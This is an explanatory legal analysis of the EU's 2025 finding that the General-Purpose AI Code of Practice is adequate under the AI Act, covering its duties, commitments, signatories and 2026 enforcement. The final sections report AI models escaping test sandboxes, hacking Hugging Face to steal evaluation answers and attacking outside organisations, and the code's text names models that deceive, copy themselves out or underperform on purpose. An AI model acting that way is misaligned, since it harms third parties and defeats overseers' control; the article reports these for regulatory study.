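# The EU's August 2025 finding that the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is adequate

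## What the law required of the code, and what a finding of adequacy does

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary rulebook for companies that develop general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. These models, such as those behind ChatGPT or Claude, can perform a wide range of tasks, and other firms can build them into their own products. Independent experts wrote the code in a process run by the European Commission, the EU's executive, which published the final text on 10 July 2025. It has three chapters, on Transparency, Copyright, and Safety and Security. On 1 August 2025 the Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, found the code adequate, meaning that a company can follow it to show that it complies with the *Artificial Intelligence Act* (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The Act's rules for GPAI models began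 to apply on 2 August.

The Act's wording, starting with the duties the code is supposed to cover, gives the finding a narrower legal effect than the word "adequate" suggests.

### The duties in Articles 53 and 55

The Act places its GPAI duties on "providers", the companies that develop a model (or have one developed) and put it on the EU market under their own name. Article 53 applies to all of them. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on the GPAI rules, a provider must:

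- keep technical documentation about the model and its development, and hand it on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises GPAI models;
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content it used for training.

Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties if they publish the model's parameters and earn no money from it. They must still have a copyright policy and a training summary.

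Article 55 adds four duties for providers of models with systemic risk, the most capable class. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this class if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. A provider can try to rebut that presumption, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold. Open-source models are not exempt from these duties. The provider must evaluate the model with standardised protocols and state-of-the-art tools, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. It must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level. It must also track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, and secure both the model and its physical infrastructure.

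These provisions are short, and Article 55 does not specify which evaluations a company should run, how much risk is too much, or what level of cybersecurity is adequate against which kind of thief. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), published on 18 July, fill in a little of this. In them, the Commission interprets the duty to report serious incidents as covering serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of a model's parameters or a model's copying them out by itself. But the guidelines mostly settle who has these duties and leave open how to carry them out.

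EU product law normally handles that second question with harmonised standards. Legislators write general requirements, European standardisation bodies write the technical detail, and a company that follows the standard is legally presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. No such standards existed for GPAI models in 2025. Marcelin and Apraxine (2025), in *The European Union's AI code of practice*, a briefing for members of the European Parliament, expected them "in a few years". The duties were still due to apply in August 2025, so the code served as a stopgap. The European Commission, in its guidelines, called a code of practice a "temporary tool" for the period before standards arrive.

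### Who wrote it, and when

The AI Office opened a call for participants on 30 July 2024, two days before the AI Act entered into force. Nearly 1,000 people and organisations joined the opening plenary on 30 September, and the work was then split by topic among four working groups. The chairs and vice-chairs, independent experts chosen by the AI Office, wrote the text. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page in March 2025, participants could comment in meetings or in writing within two weeks, and model providers also had separate workshops with the chairs. The second draft came out on 19 December 2024 and the third on 11 March 2025.

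The European Commission counted thirteen experts, more than 1,400 participants, over 1,600 written submissions and 40 workshops in the drafting of the code. Its release of 10 July, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), gave a looser figure of over 1,000 stakeholders. The code contains twelve commitments and, by Marcelin and Apraxine's count, 40 measures under them.

Article 56 of the Act, which governs codes of practice, set a deadline of 2 May 2025, but the experts delivered the code about ten weeks late. That left the Commission and the AI Board three weeks to judge it before the duties applied on 2 August, and they finished with one day left.

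### The test in Article 56

The *Article 56* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives both the original wording and the version in force since July 2026. The core of the test is in paragraph 6 of the original, which required the AI Office and the Board to judge whether a code would "cover the obligations provided for in Articles 53 and 55" and then publish "their assessment of the adequacy" of the codes. The Act does not define adequacy separately, but on the face of paragraph 6, a code is adequate if it covers those obligations.

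Earlier paragraphs of Article 56 describe what a good code should contain, and they give "cover" some content. Under paragraph 2 the code should deal with at least four matters:

- how providers keep their documentation up to date;
- how detailed the training summary should be;
- what types of systemic risk exist at EU level, and where they come from;
- how providers assess and manage those risks, and document the work, in proportion to the severity and probability of the risks.

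Under paragraph 4, the code should state its objectives clearly and contain commitments or measures that will achieve them, "including key performance indicators as appropriate". It should also take due account of the interests of everyone concerned, including people whom the models affect. Under paragraph 5, participants should report regularly to the AI Office on what they have done and what resulted, with lighter expectations for smaller companies.

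Under paragraphs 2 and 4, the AI Office and the Board "shall aim to ensure" that the code meets these requirements, and paragraph 5 gives the same task to the AI Office alone. This wording obliges officials to steer the drafting, but it hardly sets a standard that the finished text must meet. "As appropriate" weakens the requirement for indicators further, because a code with no numerical indicators could satisfy paragraph 4, provided someone could argue that numbers were not appropriate. Paragraph 6 imposes a firmer duty, which applies later, to regularly monitor and evaluate whether participants achieve the code's objectives. In August 2025 the authorities therefore had to judge the document without evidence of companies' conduct under it, which could not yet exist.

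Under paragraph 9, if a code could not be finalised by 2 August 2025, or if the AI Office deemed it inadequate, the Commission could set "common rules" for the Article 53 and 55 duties through an implementing act, a binding measure that the Commission adopts under powers in an existing law. Those rules would have applied to every provider, whether or not it had signed the code. The wording was "may provide", so a failed code would not have produced binding rules automatically. Providers would have had only the statutory duties until the Commission acted, and any draft rules would first have had to go through a committee of member-state experts.

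### Adequacy, approval, presumption and alternative means

Four legal mechanisms surround the code, and commentary often runs them together.

The code received an adequacy assessment, the main consequence of which is practical. The European Commission stated in its guidelines that providers can demonstrate compliance with Articles 53(1) and 55(1) by adhering to a code that the authorities have found adequate, and that it will focus enforcement for these providers on whether they keep to the code. It may also count their commitments in their favour when it sets a fine. A company that opts out of one chapter loses these benefits only for the duties that chapter covers.

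None of this makes a signatory automatically compliant. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published* cautioned clients that the code "does not provide legal certainty" and that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. In its July 2025 release, the Commission promised signatories "increased legal certainty", but the two statements conflict less than they seem to, because the Commission was comparing signatories with companies that prove compliance in other ways. A signatory knows what the regulator will look at first, but not whether the regulator or a court will be satisfied.

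If the authorities accepted a code, the original Article 56(6) let the Commission go further and approve it by implementing act. Approval would have given the code "general validity within the Union", a phrase that the Act does not define. Marcelin and Apraxine explain that a committee of member-state experts could have rejected the Commission's draft act by qualified majority. Paragraph 9 also let the Commission use an implementing act to set common rules in place of a code that was missing or inadequate.

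A provider that follows a harmonised standard gets a presumption of conformity, meaning it counts as compliant, as far as the standard covers its duties, unless someone shows otherwise. The code gives no such presumption, so a provider that follows it must still show that it complies, though it can use its adherence as evidence. If the standardisation bodies do not deliver a satisfactory standard in time, the Commission may adopt common specifications instead, again by implementing act.

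A provider that follows neither a code nor a standard must show compliance by alternative adequate means. Under Recital 117 in the Act's preamble, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 117 Implementation of harmonised codes of practice by the EU Commission*, companies may choose this route even if they simply prefer not to use the code. It takes more work, because the European Commission expects these providers to report their measures to the AI Office and explain how those measures meet the Act, for instance through a gap analysis against the code. The Commission has also warned them to expect more requests for information and for access to their models. xAI signed only the code's Safety and Security chapter, so it must show compliance on transparency and copyright by other means, according to the Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

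The suggestion of a gap analysis matters more than its place in the guidelines implies, because once the authorities have found a code adequate, it becomes the natural standard for judging companies that declined to sign it. The code remains voluntary, but a provider that doesn't follow it should be ready to explain each difference.

### Did the Commission ever "approve" the code?

The European Commission appears not to have approved the code by implementing act. In March 2025 it listed the adequacy assessment and possible approval by implementing act as separate steps at the end of its timeline. After the finding, in August 2025, Marcelin and Apraxine still described approval as something the Commission "may" do. The Commission's current page on the code mentions the adequacy finding but no implementing act. The power to approve the code this way has not existed since 27 July 2026.

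Article 53(4) of the Act allows providers to rely on codes of practice until a harmonised standard is published, but it also requires providers that neither adhere to an "approved code of practice" nor comply with a harmonised standard to demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance. Article 55(2) repeats the pattern for models with systemic risk. The only approval procedure in the Act was the implementing act. On a strict reading, no approved code has ever existed, and every signatory would have to prove its compliance by alternative means, as non-signatories must.

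That reading is hard to defend. The opening sentence of Article 53(4) lets providers rely on codes without saying that the codes must be "approved", and this reading would leave that sentence with almost no use. The Commission's guidelines cite the same two articles and treat a finding of adequacy as sufficient. When legislators amended the Act in 2026, they endorsed this view in the preamble, stating that providers should be able to rely on codes "assessed as adequate". "Approved" in Articles 53(4) and 55(2) is therefore better read as "found adequate under Article 56(6)".

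Some doubt remains, because guidelines and recitals cannot change an article of the Act, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act with final authority. The doubt matters little in practice, because even on the strict reading, a signatory could present its adherence to the code as its alternative means of compliance, and the Commission would struggle to reject a method it had itself found adequate.

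### The 2026 change to Article 56(6)

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced the whole of Article 56(6). The AI Office and the Board used to assess a code together, but the Commission now does so alone, "taking utmost account of the opinion of the Board", and publishes the result. The Board keeps a full role only in regularly monitoring how participants perform.

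Replacing "AI Office" with "Commission" changes little, since the Act had always defined the AI Office as a function of the Commission and treated references to one as references to the other. The Board's role changed more. Under the old text, it assessed the code alongside the AI Office, and in August 2025 it issued its own adequacy assessment, which the European Commission lists on the Board's page beside the separate Commission Opinion. The old text did not specify what would happen if the Board and the AI Office disagreed. Under the new text, the Commission must seriously consider the Board's view but can depart from it.

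The Omnibus removed the second subparagraph of the old paragraph 6, which allowed a code to be approved by implementing act. In recital 41, the European Union's legislators explained that codes of practice "have limited legal effect, and in particular do not grant a presumption of conformity", so approval was not strictly necessary. This is the clearest official statement of the August 2025 finding's legal effect, and it came almost a year after the finding. The recital also appears to cite the wrong article. It refers to reliance on codes under "Article 54(2)", but Article 54 covers the representatives that non-EU providers must appoint, and the provision on relying on codes is Article 55(2). The Omnibus left Articles 53(4) and 55(2) unchanged, so both still contain the word "approved" even though the approval procedure no longer exists.

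The fallback in paragraph 9 also remains. Its first condition, that no code was ready by 2 August 2025, can no longer be met. The second, that the AI Office finds a code inadequate, is not clearly tied to that date. The Commission could therefore argue that it may still impose common rules if a later assessment finds the code inadequate. Such an assessment is conceivable, since the Commission has said that the AI Office will review the code at least every two years, which suggests a review by the summer of 2027. The Omnibus does not withdraw the 2025 finding.

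## How the Commission and the AI Board judged the code

The finding of 1 August 2025 consists of Commission Opinion C(2025) 5361 (the Opinion) and a separate adequacy assessment by the AI Board. According to the European Commission, both it and the Board found the code to be an adequate voluntary tool for showing compliance with the AI Act. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board determined General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2025) reports that the Commission concluded in the Opinion that the code meets the test in Article 56(6), and noted that the Board would issue its own assessment.

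It is less clear how the Board reached its conclusion. The Commission's page on the Board lists meetings on 30 June and 24 October 2025 and none in between. The final code came out on 10 July, so members had no listed meeting at which to discuss the final text before they endorsed it. They probably agreed by written procedure (by correspondence), though the page doesn't say so. In a letter of 18 August to the French Senate, the European Commission (2025) wrote that all member states, as members of the Board, had been able to give their views when they assessed the code, and had followed the drafting closely through the Board's working group on GPAI models.

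The European Commission (2025) recorded in the minutes of a spring 2025 Board meeting that members welcomed the third draft, but that several asked for longer consultation periods and more consultation of member states. Members then had three weeks in July to judge the final version.

A separate code on labelling AI-generated content went through the same two steps in July 2026. The Commission found it adequate on 8 July and the Board endorsed that assessment the next day, according to Morais Leitão's *Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). Digital Watch's *EU AI Board reviews AI Act implementation and tech sovereignty agenda* reported that, this time, the Board had already reviewed the final text at a meeting in June.

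### The Transparency and Copyright chapters

The code's first two chapters contain one commitment each. Under the Transparency chapter, signatories draw up documentation for each model, keep it up to date and pass relevant information to companies that build on the model. The chapter includes a Model Documentation Form, which the European Commission describes as an easy way to record what the Act requires. The Commission also counted the form among the code's practical tools when it assessed the code's adequacy, according to CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance* (2025).

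The Copyright chapter covers the duty to have a copyright policy. Marcelin and Apraxine count five measures in it. One is to identify and respect rights reservations when crawling the web. Rightsholders use these notices to opt out of having their work mined for data.

The finding of adequacy does not cover compliance with copyright law, so a company that follows the code's copyright chapter could still lose a copyright case. The European Commission explained in its letter to the French Senate that the code can serve only as a tool for complying with the AI Act, and that rightsholders can still sue over individual infringements.

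Neither chapter covers the remaining duty in Article 53, which is to publish a summary of training content. The Commission dealt with it in a separate template, published on 24 July 2025, which providers must use. Read literally, Article 56(2) includes the summary's level of detail among the matters a code should cover, so the code alone leaves out one of them. The omission has hardly any practical effect, because the template applies to signatories and non-signatories alike.

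### How ten commitments cover four duties

The Safety and Security chapter contains the other ten commitments. Adequacy was hardest to judge here because Article 55 is so brief. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) turned the article's four duties into a 40-page text. Nine chairs and vice-chairs wrote it, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

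Most of the commitments cite Article 55(1) as a whole, so matching them to specific duties takes some interpretation. According to Digital Policy Alert, the Opinion itself links incident reporting to point (c) and cybersecurity to point (d).

| Duty in Article 55(1) | Commitments that carry it out |
|---|---|
| (a) Evaluate the model | 3 (risk analysis, which includes model evaluations) |
| (b) Assess and mitigate systemic risks | 1 (framework), 2 (identification), 3 (analysis), 4 (acceptance decision), 5 (safety mitigations), 8 (responsibility within the company) |
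| (c) Track and report serious incidents | 9 (incident reporting) |
| (d) Protect the model and its infrastructure | 6 (security mitigations) |
| All four | 7 (reports to the AI Office), 10 (documentation and public summaries) |

The code has at least one commitment for every duty, so the finding is easy to defend on coverage alone. The measures under each commitment determine how much a company has to do.

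### One model, from framework to incident report

A signatory developing its next flagship model first needs a Safety and Security Framework, which describes how the company manages systemic risk. The framework defines tiers of risk and the protections needed at each tier. It also estimates when the company will build a model that exceeds the highest tier it has reached so far. The company must finalise the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model and at least two weeks before release. It must then give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of finalising it.

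During development, the company runs lighter tests, which can be automated, at trigger points it chose in advance, such as a given amount of training compute. It must complete a full assessment before release.

The full assessment starts with identification. The company lists risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, and works out which of them are systemic for this model. Four risks are on the list whatever the company concludes:

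- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents.** The concern is that a model makes such weapons much easier to develop or acquire, or makes an attack much worse.
- **Loss of control.** People might lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, for example because it deceives them, copies itself or resists changes to its goals.
- **Cyber offence.** A model might enable large, sophisticated attacks, including on critical infrastructure, by finding vulnerabilities and writing the code to exploit them.
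- **Harmful manipulation.** A model might distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of powerful decision-makers, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting.

The code lists discrimination, threats to privacy and child sexual abuse material only as examples of risks to consider. A company must assess them further if it finds that they are specific to the most advanced capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale.

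For each risk it has identified, the company then writes scenarios of how harm could happen and tests the model against them. Samwald and colleagues require evaluators to draw out the model's abilities at least as well as a plausible attacker could, and to guard against a model that underperforms on purpose. Evaluators should have access, where appropriate, to a version with the fewest safeguards, and the chapter suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations. The company then estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, using either a number or a label such as "moderate".

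The company compares the results with its risk tiers, adds a safety margin and decides whether the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the company must not proceed. It has to hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add protections, and repeat the identification, analysis and decision.

Safety mitigations can include filtering the training data, training the model to refuse certain requests or limiting early access to vetted users. They must withstand deliberate attempts to break them. For security, the company defines which thieves it is defending against. These must include insiders, which covers a model copying itself out of the company's systems, and outside groups comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. The company must plan for a state intelligence service only if it counts one among its "other expected threat actors".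 A model less capable than one that anybody can already download is exempt from the security commitment.

A signatory must give the AI Office a Model Report by the day it releases a model. In the report, it must justify its decision in detail, state the conditions under which the justification would fail, and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. If the AI Office considers the signatory to be acting in good faith, the signatory can submit the full report up to 15 business days late, provided it sends an interim version without delay. Signatories publish only summaries of their frameworks and reports, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks.

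After release the company monitors how people use the model and reports serious incidents. The deadlines run from the moment it learns that its model was involved:

| Type of incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
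| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to trigger the duty. The company must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days after resolving the incident.

### When a company can do less, and when it needs outsiders

The chapter allows lighter treatment for a slightly changed version of an existing model if it is "similarly safe or safer" than a safe reference model. The company compares the two models one risk at a time. The new model must not create a materially different route to harm or have any known difference from the reference model that would materially raise the risk. It must also score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that do not materially increase the risk.

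The reference model must normally have gone through the full process, including a report to the AI Office. The only exception is for models that were on the market before 10 July 2025, when the chapter came out. They can serve as references if the company knows enough about them and has no reasonable grounds to think their risks are unacceptable. This let companies bring older models under the new rules without testing them again. The exception becomes less useful with each new generation, because a clearly more capable model can't pass the comparison.

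Lighter treatment matters most for external evaluation. By default, independent external evaluators test the model before release, in addition to the company's own team. These evaluators must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the company. The company can skip external evaluation only if the model is similarly safe or safer with regard to the risk in question, or if the company could not find qualified evaluators despite an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days. In the second case, it must count the missing evaluation as extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

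After release, the company must also give an adequate number of outsiders free access to the model's most capable version and to the one with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is similarly safe or safer. It can't normally delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. In both cases, though, the company itself first judges whether an exemption applies, and the AI Office sees its reasons in the Model Report.

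### The missing performance indicators

Article 56 calls for key performance indicators "as appropriate", and the final code has none. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from December 2024, still contained examples of indicators. The third draft, from March 2025, dropped them and gave providers more freedom in how they meet the code's safety aims, according to LexisNexis (2025).

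In the Opinion, the Commission acknowledged the absence. According to CADE's summary, the Commission reasoned that the reporting commitments, especially those on systemic risk, are adequate for current implementation. The chapter partly supports this reasoning, because its commitments on frameworks and Model Reports both cite Article 56(5), which covers regular reporting, as part of their legal basis. The argument is probably legally sufficient.

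Reporting is less convincing as a substitute for indicators. The AI Office can learn from a report what one company did, but an indicator would let it compare companies or see whether things are improving from year to year. The chapter contains many numbers, such as the 20 business days and the five samples, but they are mostly useful for checking whether a company followed the procedure and are little help in judging whether the risk went down. Because companies define their own tiers and may estimate risk in words, two Model Reports on the same danger might not be comparable at all. The Commission and the Board still have to evaluate whether the code achieves its objectives, and they will have to find their own way to measure that.

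There is a reasonable case for leaving indicators out in 2025. A fixed test score can become outdated within months, and a company can train a model specifically to reach it. The code instead requires "state of the art" methods in many places and defines the term as going beyond best practice. This keeps the requirement current as the field advances, but makes it harder to tell who has fallen short.

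### Companies set their own limits

The acceptance decision is the step that can stop a release. The company writes the criteria for it, and the chapter sets no maximum level of risk. For the four risks that every signatory must assess, the company has to use measurable tiers based on what the model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. It may use different criteria for other risks if tiers don't suit them. In every case, it must justify why its approach keeps the risk acceptable.

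Two companies could therefore set very different thresholds for unacceptable risk. One might treat biological risk as unacceptable once a model gives real help to a trained scientist, and another only once a model can guide a novice through every step. Both sets of tiers would be measurable, and each company could truthfully report that its model had stayed within its own limits.

The adequacy test did not require anything stricter, because a code can cover Article 55 without answering a question the legislators left open. The AI Office is not bound by a company's criteria. They have to be "appropriate", which the chapter defines as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk, and the office can challenge a weak justification. But with no agreed threshold, it would have to base its challenge on this general wording.

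*Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) contends that the code requires risk tiers and thresholds without giving companies enough guidance on putting them into practice. In *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*, the law firm Paul, Weiss noted that the final version had less detail on risk frameworks than earlier ones, and suggested that the Commission may be hoping for a consensus to emerge from the market. If one does, the AI Office will be supervising companies under a standard that they largely wrote themselves.

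### What Commitment 8 still left to interpret

Commitment 8, on who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk, is one of the more concrete parts of the chapter. Measure 8.1 divides the work into four responsibilities and describes an arrangement that is presumed to be good enough:

- a board committee or another independent body oversees risk management;
- executives who run research or products own the risks that their work creates;
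- a different executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors the process, and must not also run research or products;
- an internal audit function, or something equivalent, gives the board assurance that the process works.

Yet on 28 October 2026, almost fifteen months after the finding of adequacy, the EU Publications Office published the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), which examines how Commitment 8 should be interpreted and what companies should prioritise. It concentrates on Measure 8.1, which it finds needs the most clarification of the commitment's three measures. It interprets the text as lawyers interpret statutes, considering the ordinary meaning of the words, then their context, then their purpose. It also draws on practice in other safety-critical industries, and uses the results to set out priorities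 for each measure and a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1.

The wording shows why a company might want such a checklist. A company may allocate the responsibilities "as suitable" for its structure, so it can depart from the model arrangement, but the measure doesn't specify how far. Measure 8.2 requires appropriate staff, money, information and computing power without giving amounts. Measure 8.3 requires a "healthy risk culture" and offers optional examples of indicators, such as anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns. These examples are about the closest thing to performance indicators in the chapter.

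This is consistent with the finding of adequacy, because a code can cover a duty in words that still need interpreting. But if the measure with a ready-made organisational chart needed this much explanation, the measure on acceptable risk, which has no model answer, probably needs more.

### When the code has to change

Under the Commission's Opinion, the AI Office is to monitor how companies implement the code and coordinate updates at least every two years. CADE lists technological developments, emerging risks and experience from enforcement as possible reasons for a change. New technical standards could also prompt one, because under Article 56(8), as quoted on euaiact.com's *Article 56* page, the AI Office is to encourage reviews of codes "in particular in light of emerging standards". The Commission also kept the option of reassessing whether the code is adequate.

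Two years between revisions of the code is slow compared with the deadlines the chapter sets for signatories. A signatory must reassess its framework at least every 12 months after release, and update the report on its most capable models every six months unless an exception applies. Between revisions, what companies have to do will therefore change mainly with how they and the AI Office interpret the phrase "state of the art".

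## Which companies signed, and what signing has changed

The adequacy finding gave AI companies a way to prove compliance that the regulator had accepted in advance. Most large Western developers signed the code, but xAI signed only one of its three chapters and Meta declined to sign. The Commission could not enforce the rules until August 2026. The first two companies it has publicly named in its inquiries, OpenAI and Anthropic, had both signed the whole code.

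### Who is on the list

Some 26 companies were on the first list of signatories of 1 August 2025 (Kroet, 2025, *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*), including Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, France's Mistral AI and Germany's Aleph Alpha. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) also named Anthropic. Elon Musk's xAI had announced on 31 July that it would sign only the Safety and Security chapter (Reuters, 2025, *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*). Meta had already refused to sign, saying that the code restricts innovation.

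The European Commission listed 28 full signatories on 17 April 2026 and 21 on 1 August, the day before enforcement began. Eight small organisations were no longer listed: Accexible, AI Alignment Solutions, Cyber Institute, Euc Inovação Portugal, Humane Technology, Lawise, re-inventa and Virtuo Turing. One organisation, AI Studio Delta, was new.

The Commission gives no reason for the changes on its page. According to its FAQ, a signatory may withdraw at any time, and the Commission publishes a signature only if the company agrees, so a name may have disappeared because the company left the code or because it no longer wanted to be listed. The FAQ also says that potential future providers can sign, so some of the eight may never have put a GPAI model on the market and may have had no compliance to demonstrate. The timing would fit a cleanup of the list before enforcement started, but that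 is a guess.

No Chinese developer is on the list that the European Commission had online in September 2026. Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are all missing.

The number of signatories is a poor measure of the code's reach. The Safety and Security chapter matters only to the few companies with the most advanced models, and many of the 21 signatories are probably not among them. The eight departures therefore matter much less than the absence of Meta and the Chinese developers. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the separate code on labelling AI-generated content had more than 180 organisations on its first list, but labelling duties affect far more companies.

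### Three companies, three routes

If Anthropic, xAI and Meta each released a new model with systemic risk in the EU, they would have the same legal duties, and each would have to publish a summary of the model's training content using the same template. They would differ in how they show that they meet their other duties.

Anthropic fills in the Model Documentation Form, follows the copyright measures, and sends the AI Office its safety framework and Model Report. The AI Office then mainly checks whether Anthropic has done what the code requires.

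xAI sends the same framework and report. For documentation and copyright it has to put together its own evidence. It could do this with a gap analysis against the two chapters it rejected. Nothing stops it from using the Commission's form for this, though filling in the form would not give it a signatory's benefits.

Meta has to do this for every duty, so it must also explain how its evaluations, risk mitigation, incident reporting and security satisfy Article 55. It could start from *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI. The paper compares company safety frameworks, including a version of Meta's dated 14 July 2025, with the code's measures. Meta's own gap analysis would have to be much more detailed.

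Chinese developers that offer models in the EU are in Meta's position unless they have signed without agreeing to have their signatures published. The institute's comparison includes DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud but lists no safety framework for any of them, so they might have to write much of their evidence from scratch.

### What a signature is worth

Bertuzzi expected signatories to face less scrutiny and smaller fines. Scrutiny would be lighter because signatories have already told the AI Office which measures they follow. The European Commission has said that it will typically need more detail from companies that have not signed, including about changes they make to a model throughout its life.

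The Commission accepted that signatories would need time to implement parts of the code, such as the cybersecurity measures in Commitment 6. The AI Office said that if a signatory did not implement everything immediately, it would not necessarily treat the company as having broken its commitments. It would assume good faith and help the company implement the rest.

The Commission set no end date for the goodwill it promised signatories, and it made no such promise to other companies. It gave up little by making the promise, since it could not fine any company, signatory or not, during the first year.

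The effect of signing on fines is harder to estimate. Article 101 of the AI Act requires the Commission to consider commitments made in a code when it sets a fine, alongside the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, but it specifies no fixed discount. A signatory that seriously tried to comply should be able to argue for a lower fine, but one that ignored the code would have a weak case.

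Signatories also set up the Signatory Taskforce, a forum chaired by the AI Office, to discuss what the code means and help companies apply it consistently. It first met on 30 January 2026, and its members included OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, according to *AI model developers see EU launch task force* (Bertuzzi, 2026). The group coordinates on guidance, technical developments and research.

A seat on the signatory taskforce could be one of the more valuable benefits of signing. Much of the Safety and Security chapter depends on terms such as "appropriate" and "state of the art", and companies in regular discussion with the AI Office can influence how it interprets them. Meta has no seat because it did not sign, yet the AI Office may well judge Meta's alternative measures by the taskforce's interpretation.

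### When the Commission can fine, and how much

The Commission could not enforce the GPAI duties during their first year. It could investigate, order corrective measures and impose fines only from 2 August 2026, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Until then it depended on cooperation. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, said requests for information and access to models would become mandatory only when those powers took effect.

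Article 111(3) of the Act gives providers until 2 August 2027 to bring into compliance any model they placed on the EU market before 2 August 2025. A company that replaces its models every few months gains little from the extra time, because each new model must comply from the day it goes on the market.

The maximum fine is 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore be fined up to €300 million. The €15 million limit applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million, so the smaller the company, the larger the maximum fine is in proportion to its turnover. For a company with a turnover of €200 million, it is 7.5% of turnover.

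Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* describes the steps the Commission can take before it gets that far. Companies must answer a formal request for information. If one does not, the Commission can send another and then fine the company for failing to reply. It can also evaluate models itself, require specific changes and, as a last resort, fine companies for non-compliance.

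### The first requests for information

The Commission used its new powers within a month. In an interview Euractiv published on 26 August 2026, Virkkunen said the Commission had sent its first formal requests that week. She did not name the recipients but confirmed that they included some developers of the "most advanced" models. Other providers received none because the Commission had been in close contact with them for months.

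Virkkunen confirmed the requests in two speeches in October, which Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, quotes and summarises. The Commission's questions covered three subjects:

- how companies secure their models and physical infrastructure, including against theft by people or by an AI;
- how much access they give external evaluators, and what they do with safety recommendations from outside;
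- how they monitor the use of a model after release.

The Safety and Security chapter covers all three, so the Commission's first questions about safety closely followed the code. In a July 2026 press release, the Commission had described the code as further specifying the Act's requirements, which is a bigger role than it usually gives the code when calling it a voluntary tool.

The AI Office also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. It contacted developers that had not published the training summary or had not answered informal questions about copyright. The public list had only 21 full signatories plus xAI, so the AI Office questioned at least nine companies that were not on it.

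### The agents that escaped from tests

The later inquiries arose from incidents in the summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a secure test environment, according to The Next Web. The models used a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, then hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. They were trying to steal the answers to the evaluation they were taking.

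Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. In September, Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). The model found information online and guessed login details that it believed were within the scope of the test. All three developers are full signatories.

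Constantin, citing the news outlet Euronews, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but that the office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* of 25 November 2026 confirms that both companies received requests about "loss-of-control incidents". The Commission asked them about every instance in which a model had breached containment, whether the incidents affected the EU, and what they had since changed in their risk assessment, safety and security. The Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts that advises on enforcement, contributed questions.

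The Commission also wanted information on reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor, according to Uuk's (2026) summary in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Its November account doesn't mention Google.

### Does the research exemption cover them?

Article 2(8) of the AI Act excludes research, testing and development work on a model before its provider places it on the market or puts it into service. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. Scannell thought it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a company puts an agent into service if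 the agent escapes.

An unnamed Commission official took the opposite view, telling Euronews that the Commission will not enforce the Act during the testing phase, but that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the incident affected customers in the EU. According to Euronews, the Commission compares such an escape to a virus getting out of a laboratory.

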